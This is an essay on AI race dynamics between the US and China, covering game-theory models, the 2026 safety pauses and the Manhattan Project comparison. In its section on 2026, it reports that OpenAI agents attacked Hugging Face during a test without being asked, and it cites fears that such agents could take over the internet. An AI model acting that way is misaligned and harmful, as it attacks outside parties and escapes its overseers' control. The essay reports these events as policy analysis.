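| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest here when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to take a large risk for a small gain in speed. Once capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival just behind has to cut its safety sharply. But public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and risk-taking strongly affects who wins, because a leader that sees a wide gap can take fewer risks.

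Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study a race between states for a dangerous military technology and are less pessimistic about openness. They find the same two effects, but public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small performance advantage makes victory much more likely. A race for a decisive military advantage would fit that description, while openness would be less risky in a long commercial contest.

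### When each side can respond

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leading developer uses its whole lead for safety, because extra speed gains it nothing once it is sure to win. The developer also chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states would deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. Keeping a rival weak can therefore restrain it. The result does not establish the same restraint for a laggard that is both capable and bitterly hostile, which is how American hawks tend to describe China.

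*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the leader has a reason to hurry. Two firms can each change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum, and each earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Once the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

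Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Example | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and mutual restraint are both possible |
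| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Mutual restraint is stable, and racing at all times is not |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a slightly more capable leader. If the rival is going to race whatever happens, the leader races too, because its future profits are then worth 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain.

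When restraint works in this model, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing forever. Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead and be careful at the same time, but the model allows this only to a limited extent. The result concerns profit-seeking firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

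Their result on information also runs counter to the earlier one. Firms can hide a new model before they deploy it, and a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger advantage before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, firms therefore keep restraining themselves only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use what they know only to judge how hard they have to compete. Rivals who can respond to each other can also use what they know to punish a breach, which gives both a reason to keep to an agreement.

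A smaller lead can also make the leader less willing to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and if both stop, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−D / σ))

where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If D is twice σ, the frontrunner still wins 88 per cent of the time. If D is equal to σ, it wins only 73 per cent of the time. More uncertainty has the same effect as a smaller lead, so a country that cannot tell how far ahead it is may refuse a pause it could afford.

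Even a very large lead would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger a racer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A wide lead should mainly reduce the pressure from the contest. A developer with no rivals might still move too fast if it wanted profits soon and other people bore much of the risk.

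A longer American lead could also make Chinese developers more reckless. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a safe choice moves a company one step forward and an unsafe one moves it one and a half steps but adds to its risk of a setback. A separate study of an idealised race found that falling behind drives unsafe development, though real laggards may not act the same way. Such recklessness matters because a developer in second place can also lose control of a dangerous system, a risk that Armstrong's model excludes by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

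### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players and treat each country or company as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to artificial general intelligence, notes that the real race may have many players. It also takes the speed of safety research as given, although countries could choose to spend more on it. That assumption matters a great deal for a lead in chips, because a country with plenty of compute could use some of it to speed up safety research.

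Another common assumption in the models is that precautions slow a developer down. Some do, such as months of testing. But customers want AI that follows instructions and does not break into other people's computers, so part of safety research also improves the product. The larger that part is, the less safety depends on the lead.

Another doubtful assumption is that the race has a single finish line. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it suggests that one side will eventually win for good. If the competition continues indefinitely, a leader that uses its whole lead for safety work this year will have none left for the next dangerous system.

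Finally, both sides in the models are usually equally skilled at safety. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories take less care. It cites a count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, against 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a model that refuses malicious requests is not necessarily one its developers can control. Still, if American laboratories do take more care, an American lead reduces the danger even if they don't use it to be more cautious.

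### How the leaders behaved in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. The company had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the logic of s = D / e, in which a small lead justifies less caution. Because the competitor could be American, a large U.S. lead over China would not by itself restore the pledge.

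The companies did pause that summer, but accidents were the reason. During a test in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a delay to its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Accidents also led OpenAI to announce in September a broader halt to training and tool use for its most capable models. The August pauses used up weeks of a lead of months, so both companies evidently had more room to slow down than they had been using.

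Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something more deliberate on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

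1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

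Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time making AI controllable, though he does not want to stop training.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow down. If they slowed by more than the lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. So his essay also urges the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from using chips remotely in foreign data centres, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

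A lead of four to eight months is too short to cover a delay of one or two years, and much of the widening would come after the period that worries him most. A long lead would also be hard to get. If China's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold one. If China had to rely on its own factories and its growth fell to sixfold, the required advantages would be sixfold and 36-fold. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. That implies a lead of 11 months at the faster growth rate and 16 months at the slower one, so a one-year lead looks attainable but a two-year lead does not.

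The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism. It describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when its chip supply falls. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident data with Beijing.

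Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the debate was about when slowing down would be prudent. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone could protect the company's position, though that doesn't make the danger less real.

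Trump refused, calling the effort to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", which in Armstrong's terms amounts to claiming that e is close to 1. But his administration has not tried to make the lead as large as it could. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* contrasts Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible" with Trump's openness to selling China the H200. Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering, a small sign that demands for a larger lead can also raise enmity.

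### If the lead will not last

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If China will eventually make enough good chips for itself, restricting that access will work only until then, and the United States has to use its lead before the lead is gone.

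Hurrying to build transformative AI while America is still ahead, as some people recommend, makes sense only if arriving first brings an advantage that lasts after China has its own chips. Hurrying would also use the lead for speed, leaving the country less time to make the most dangerous systems safe before it reaches them.

The other way to use a lead that is about to shrink is to make an agreement early. In Armstrong's model, an agreement that halves enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 if the lead, D, is still 0.2. Once D has fallen to 0.1, the same agreement raises safety by only half as much, from 0.2 to 0.4. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if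 the gap between the rivals is within a certain range, so the chance to make one may pass.

The follower may prefer to wait, however. If Beijing expects its own chips to improve its position by 2030, it has little reason to accept terms that reflect its weakness in 2026. Washington could offer something China wants now, such as chips, but that would shrink the lead that gives it bargaining power.

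The American lead in chips is probably not shrinking fast enough to justify haste. China is unlikely to match American chip production this decade, and in one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027. If export controls hold and Taiwan's factories keep running, the United States could have as large a lead in compute in 2028 as it has now. AI systems that speed up AI research are a more pressing reason to act early, because they could lead to dangerous models before either country's chip supply changes much.

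## What did the Manhattan Project do, and how far does the comparison hold?

People who want the United States to hurry while it is ahead often cite the Manhattan Project, in which the government turned a new discovery in physics into a working weapon within a few years. The project was a remarkable feat of organisation, but it began as a race against a German programme that never got beyond laboratory research, and the general in charge badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own bomb.

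### How the United States built the bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission that releases a great deal of energy. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs, in a letter he signed and the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial budget of $6,000, but little happened until a British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

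Roosevelt tentatively approved the project in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, about two and a half years after final approval.

The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project and put General Leslie Groves, who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, in charge in September 1942. Within days he had bought about 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore that a Belgian company was storing in New York, and obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating for materials. The "DX" rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission requested for AI suppliers in 2024 would work much the same way.

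Private companies and universities did most of the Manhattan Project's work under government contracts. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. The government owned the plants, the material and the bombs, so the contractors had no product of their own to sell.

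Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear weapons, puts the cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 80 per cent of this paid for the plants that made bomb material, and only 4 per cent went to Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the total was spent on building plants and other one-off costs rather than on running them. The project used around 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity, and about 130,000 people worked on it, roughly one American in a thousand. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

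The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's cost through 1946 at $2.2 billion, 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. That is $22 billion in 2008 prices by its conversion. Wellerstein, using an index of labour costs, gets $30 billion in 2012 prices. Adjusted for inflation since those years, the two figures are roughly $33 billion and $43 billion in today's money. In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Wellerstein prefers the higher conversions because consumer prices are a poor guide to the cost of a large construction project.

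Spending as a share of GDP is a better measure of the effort. The project peaked at 0.4 per cent, equivalent to about $125 billion a year now. The largest American technology companies already spend more than that on data centres. The trillion-dollar computing cluster Aschenbrenner forecasts would cost more than 20 times as much as the entire Manhattan Project.

### Several routes at once

Groves spent so much partly because nobody knew which method would work. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. The project paid for several methods of obtaining them at once. The costs in the table are Wellerstein's.

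| Method | Cost to the end of 1945 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | $478 million | Final stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion of uranium | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Thermal diffusion of uranium | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors | $390 million | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
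| Heavy water for a different type of reactor | $27 million | A backup, hardly used during the war |

Groves's memoir, excerpted in *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded the national supply* (2025), describes cutting a longer list of methods for enriching uranium to two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion. He added thermal diffusion only in 1944. Copper was so scarce that the electromagnetic plant used about 14,700 tons of silver, borrowed from the Treasury, for its magnets.

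The benefit of parallel routes is easy to calculate. If each of n independent routes has a probability p of working in time, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each route has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 50 per cent with a single route and 87.5 per cent with three independent ones. The Manhattan Project's routes were not fully independent, since they competed for workers and materials, but the principle explains why a country at war would pay for several. It also complicates the idea of merging today's AI laboratories, because rival companies already try different methods and a merged project would have to preserve that variety deliberately.

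Parallel work also protected the project from surprises. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors would start to react too early for this to work. They switched to a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and had it ready in about a year.

Brookings, a think tank, estimates in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* that the bombs and test devices cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices. This average is misleading because the plants could keep producing. By August 1945 Groves expected to have material for about three more bombs a month.

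### The race against Germany

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941. Germany had excellent physicists, its chemists had discovered fission, and its army had captured a large stock of Belgian uranium. Many scientists in America thought Germany was ahead.

In June 1942, however, six months before Roosevelt's final approval, Hitler decided against a crash programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explains that his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. Wellerstein adds that the Germans never came close to turning their laboratory knowledge into industrial production. He thinks this matters much more than whether their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, fully understood chain reactions.

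Washington took more than two years to find this out. Groves had set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence of German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to getting one. In April 1945 the team reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, in a cave in Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942.

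Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project only because he thought an Allied bomb might deter Germany from using one. He left in December 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program, and is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. By his own later account, he heard Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

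Almost everyone else stayed. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece on the website Common Dreams, concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a duty to use it. But Rotblat's example suggests that a single scientist has very little influence over a project of this size. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused surrender terms, but this did not change the policy either.

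The work continued partly because Japan was still fighting. Germany was not the only intended target in May 1943, when the committee overseeing Groves discussed dropping the first bomb on Japanese ships in the Pacific. Most of the construction was also complete by late 1944, so stopping would have saved little money and left the government to explain a two-billion-dollar failure.

Another essay on Common Dreams opposes a Manhattan Project for AI and argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the American project got going. This is correct in hindsight but does not show that starting was a mistake. Wellerstein calculates that $7 of every $1,000 the United States spent on the war went to the bomb. That was a reasonable price for insurance against even a small chance that Hitler alone would have it.

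The larger mistake was not requiring anyone to reconsider the project when its original reason disappeared. The Bulletin argues that the sprint did nothing to deter Hitler and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Someone would probably have built a bomb eventually, because physicists in several countries already understood fission. But a slower American effort might have finished after the war, when there was less pressure to use the bomb.

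Americans know much more about Chinese AI today than they knew about German physics in 1942. Outsiders can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but they know far less about China's total compute and would find it hard to detect a secret state project. Before starting a crash program like the one it began in 1942, Washington would want to know whether Beijing has already started one. In December 2026, China's leading AI companies were still competing with one another.

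Racing as a precaution is also riskier with AI than it was with the bomb, if the warnings about losing control of AI are right. In 1942, an unnecessary race would mainly have wasted money and labour, but an unnecessary AI race could itself lead to a disastrous loss of control.

### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves also tried to keep uranium away from other countries, which is the closest historical parallel to the controls on chips. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as its chairman, to buy uranium and thorium outside their own territories. The most valuable source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where the richest ore was about 65 per cent uranium oxide, compared with well under 1 per cent in many other deposits. The Belgian government in exile agreed in September 1944 to sell the Congo's output to the trust. By the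 end of 1945, Groves estimated that the two allies and their suppliers controlled about 97 per cent of the world's uranium production.

The Americans also used force to deny uranium to the Soviet Union. In March 1945, at Groves's request, American bombers destroyed a uranium works north of Berlin before Soviet troops could reach it. A month later an Allied team removed about 1,100 tons of ore from a part of Germany that the Soviet army was due to occupy.

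Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, largely because he thought it lacked good ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific administrators on the project, had guessed three or four. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023) describes a meeting in October 1945 at which Truman asked Oppenheimer when the Soviets would have a bomb. In the version usually told, Oppenheimer did not know, and Truman said they never would. In July 1949 American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

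In 1945 Soviet scientists searching Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, is said to have estimated that this saved him about a year. Spies at Los Alamos also supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which historians commonly think saved another one or two years. Adding both savings to the four years the Soviets took after Hiroshima gives six or seven years, which is still less than half of Groves's estimate.

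His biggest error was therefore to underestimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could get by putting enough people to work on poorer ore. It mined poor deposits in Central Asia, then took over better ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. A ton of the best Congolese ore contained as much uranium as 650 tons of ore at 0.1 per cent, so a country without access to the Congo needed many more miners. Stalin could order people to dig, and he used prisoners as well as paid workers. A shortage of uranium did hold up the first Soviet reactors, so denying the Soviets ore had some effect, but it gained perhaps a year or two, while Groves had counted on more than a decade.

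Other countries' experience also suggests that denial works best against governments with other reasons to stop. Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy notes that South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to succeed anyway. China is much richer and less dependent on Washington than any of them were when they started.

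### Why chips are harder to replace

China's use of older lithography machines looks a little like refining uranium from poor ore, since both are wasteful and a government can decide to pay for the waste. But refined uranium is the same whether it comes from poor ore or the Congo's rich ore, while a chip from SMIC's older process is slower than one from TSMC however much China spends on making it. A country can also find uranium under its own soil, whereas EUV machines took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop.

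Chips also become outdated quickly. Uranium-235 bought in 1944 would still work in a bomb today, whereas the four-year-old H100 is already well behind Nvidia's newest chips. A stockpile therefore helps China for a few years at most, and a Chinese factory that can match an old Nvidia chip is still behind.

Whether this makes denial effective depends on what China needs the chips for. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium, and a country that produced that much four years later could still build the same bomb. But the compute needed for a given level of AI falls over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 81 units of compute today will take one unit in four years (3^4 = 81). Export controls can therefore delay a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, but probably not for long. They are more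 useful in a continuing contest over who has the best models and can run the most copies, because the compute needed to lead keeps rising.

In the atomic race, the Soviet Union lagged further behind the United States in the number of bombs it had than in the ability to build one. It tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, when the United States already had about 170. China is likewise much closer to the United States in the quality of its best models than in the number of chips it can make.

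Judged by production alone, chip controls have already done better than the uranium monopoly. Four years after the first broad controls, China still cannot make enough good chips for its own needs. It has not had to, because it has been able to buy, rent and smuggle foreign ones, whereas the Soviet Union could not rent reactors from American companies.

Outsiders can also measure a rival's chip supply more easily than its supply of bomb material. Wellerstein explains in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) that production figures for bomb material were among the nuclear programme's most closely guarded secrets, because a rival could use them to estimate the number of bombs. Huawei also conceals a good deal, but it has to publish prices and specifications to attract customers.

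### Where AI differs from the bomb

Officials and company heads use the nuclear comparison for opposite purposes. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that the Energy Department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and promised that America would win. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes people who use the comparison to argue for restraint, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A technology could need control, as nuclear weapons do, even if a Manhattan-style project would not be good at building it.

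The Manhattan Project had a single clear goal, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as one of the main reasons it succeeded. The Service contrasts it with later energy research, which had to deliver cheap, clean and secure energy all at once. Everyone at the first test could see that the bomb worked. A project to build AGI would first have to decide what AGI is, because the Commission's definition leaves that unclear. Without a clear definition, its managers could declare success too early or never finish.

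Groves's physicists could also use theory to predict roughly what would happen. They could calculate how much uranium a bomb needed, and they trusted the simpler uranium design so much that the Army Air Forces dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without a full test. When some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, they calculated how quickly the burning gas would lose energy and concluded that it would not. AI developers can estimate fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, but they cannot calculate which abilities it will gain or whether people will be able to control it. They therefore have no comparable way to rule out a disaster in advance.

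The government was the bomb's only customer. Groves did not need to make it cheap, pleasant to use or better than a competitor's, and nobody lost money while it was secret. AI companies sell to businesses and the public. They pay for chips with the income and find faults through users' feedback. A guarded state project would lose most of that income and feedback unless it also ran a commercial service, which would make secrecy much harder.

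AI also has far more uses than nuclear weapons do. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that modeling AI policy on nuclear weapons policy is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. This creates a practical difficulty for a national project, since the same model may write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in a power grid. If the state kept the model to itself, the hospital couldn't use it, but releasing it would give up much of the control that justified the project.

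The public release of an AI model has no real nuclear counterpart, according to a passage Gibbons quotes from the *Foreign Affairs* essay. She points out that a president who launches a missile causes the harm directly, while most of AI's harm comes later, when other people use a released model maliciously. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the essay, contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can count, with AI models, which anyone who has them can copy, transfer and adapt. Soviet scientists had a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but still needed four years to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model can use it as soon as they have enough chips to run it.

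### Private money and private talent

The economic historian Adam Tooze, writing in the *Financial Times* in October 2026, thinks the largest difference is who pays and who is in charge. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded university science, which the Trump administration now opposes. AI grew out of work on search engines and advertising by private companies, which first paid for it from their own large reserves and have since turned to Wall Street for money. The industry's leaders are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest, which makes many people distrust their warnings.

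Peggy Noonan makes a similar argument in a *Wall Street Journal* column, which Mint republished as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. She writes that the government started, supervised and understood the bomb project, whereas private companies started AI and no senior part of the government fully understands what they are doing. She is right that the government started the bomb project, but in 1942 "the government" meant a very small group under the president's authority, and the public had no say. The Congressional Research Service says the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and that congressional leaders gave the project almost a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

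The two projects also differ in what existed at the start. In 1942 no company owned a uranium plant of any useful size or had a commercial reason to build one, so public money created plants that would not otherwise have existed. By contrast, the chips, data centres and laboratories for advanced AI already exist, and private investors are paying for more, so a government takeover would mostly change who controls them.

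Recruiting would be a similar problem. Groves could recruit physicists from universities and from among refugees, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had strong personal reasons to want Hitler defeated. Today's best AI researchers already work for well-funded companies, many are foreign citizens, and they don't have a world war as a reason to move to a guarded site for less money. The companies have also borrowed the Manhattan Project's recruiting method. In 2015 Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk, with about 50 of the best people in the field, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026). OpenAI began later that year.

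### Was being first decisive?

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that people now compare this period with the possible effects of superintelligence. The bombs helped end the war against Japan, although historians disagree about how much they mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. But the monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin.

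One reason is that early bombs were few and relatively weak. Tooze points out that they could destroy individual cities but not civilisation, which became a danger with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war to preserve their advantage. The first country to reach superintelligence might well face the same limits, because a large advantage is worth less if the government isn't prepared to use it.

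Being first could still matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because a system that does AI research may help its owner extend the lead. Atomic bombs could not do weapons research, so nuclear history cannot show whether a lead in AI would last.

### What supporters of the analogy get right

Some writers defend nuclear comparisons without wanting to repeat the Manhattan Project. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that AI belongs alongside nuclear weapons rather than electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because it brings systemic risks and brinkmanship, and institutions are not ready for it. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, draws lessons from the Cold War and compares the AI race to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash unless one swerves. He thinks AI is less stable than nuclear deterrence was. Both comparisons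 concern the danger that followed the bomb, so they are better arguments for restraint than for building quickly.

The Manhattan Project still offers supporters of a national AI project some good evidence that the American government can act fast when it believes the stakes justify it. In two and a half years Groves built industries that had not existed before, paid for several uncertain methods at once and changed direction when one failed. The project is a counterexample to the claim that governments are always too slow or timid to build advanced technology.

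The emphasis on industry also fits AI better than many critics allow. Germany had capable physicists but no industrial programme, and it did not come close to building a bomb. China likewise has capable AI researchers but too few chips. If building advanced AI depends mainly on very large data centres, then power stations, factories and supplies of scarce parts matter as much as ideas, and governments have considerable influence over all three.

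Security also supports the analogy, because a state can guard a site and screen its workers in ways that companies rarely attempt, though Soviet spies still got into Los Alamos.

The comparison is most persuasive on responsibility. If a technology could kill millions of people, it seems wrong to leave the main decisions to a few companies competing for customers and investors. The United States applied this principle to nuclear weapons and never let private firms own them. In 1946 Congress transferred the wartime plants and laboratories from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. That may be a better precedent for public control of AI than the secret project of 1942, because it was designed to govern a dangerous technology in peacetime rather than to win a race. But the commission took over property the government already owned, while an AI equivalent would have to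 regulate private laboratories or buy them.

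## Would state funding and central direction speed up AI?

A government could speed up AI by paying for more of it, or by using powers that companies lack. Private investors already pay for today's chips and data centres, so public money can add much less than it could in 1942.

### The sums

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. A press count in the spring put the figure at about $725 billion, and *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) forecasts a total close to $750 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings abroad. Still, $730 billion is about 2.3 per cent of American GDP, or $2 billion a day.

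| Spending | Amount | Time the four firms take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's money | $33–43 billion | 17 to 22 days |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%), applied to today's economy | about $125 billion a year | 9 weeks |
| Apollo programme's peak share of GDP (0.8%), applied to today's economy | about $250 billion a year | 18 weeks |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | over $5 billion | 2.5 days |
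| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | about $468 million | under 6 hours |

The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, is short of money even for that purpose. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee then proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Companies have promised the programme $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help, half as much as all the federal agencies together. A project with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would need about 270 times the Senate committee's figure every year, and Congress no longer grants unrestricted funding.

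### What the state could add

But money does not remove every obstacle. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first limit on larger training runs, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

A power plant of more than three gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. In a study for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) suggest the federal government could shorten the wait by giving priority ratings to a data centre's orders for turbines and transformers, speeding up federal permits and offering land. In 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres and power plants.

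State help with power is cheap compared with chips. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 gigawatts of gas power, more than New York City uses on average, would cost about $8 billion. But a priority order for turbines at first only moves another buyer, perhaps a city's electricity company, down the queue, without adding to the supply.

The same is true of chips. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers can make only a limited number each year. If Washington suddenly tried to buy $125 billion worth, it would mostly raise the price and take chips away from American companies. Public money would increase the supply only by paying for new factories, which take years to build.

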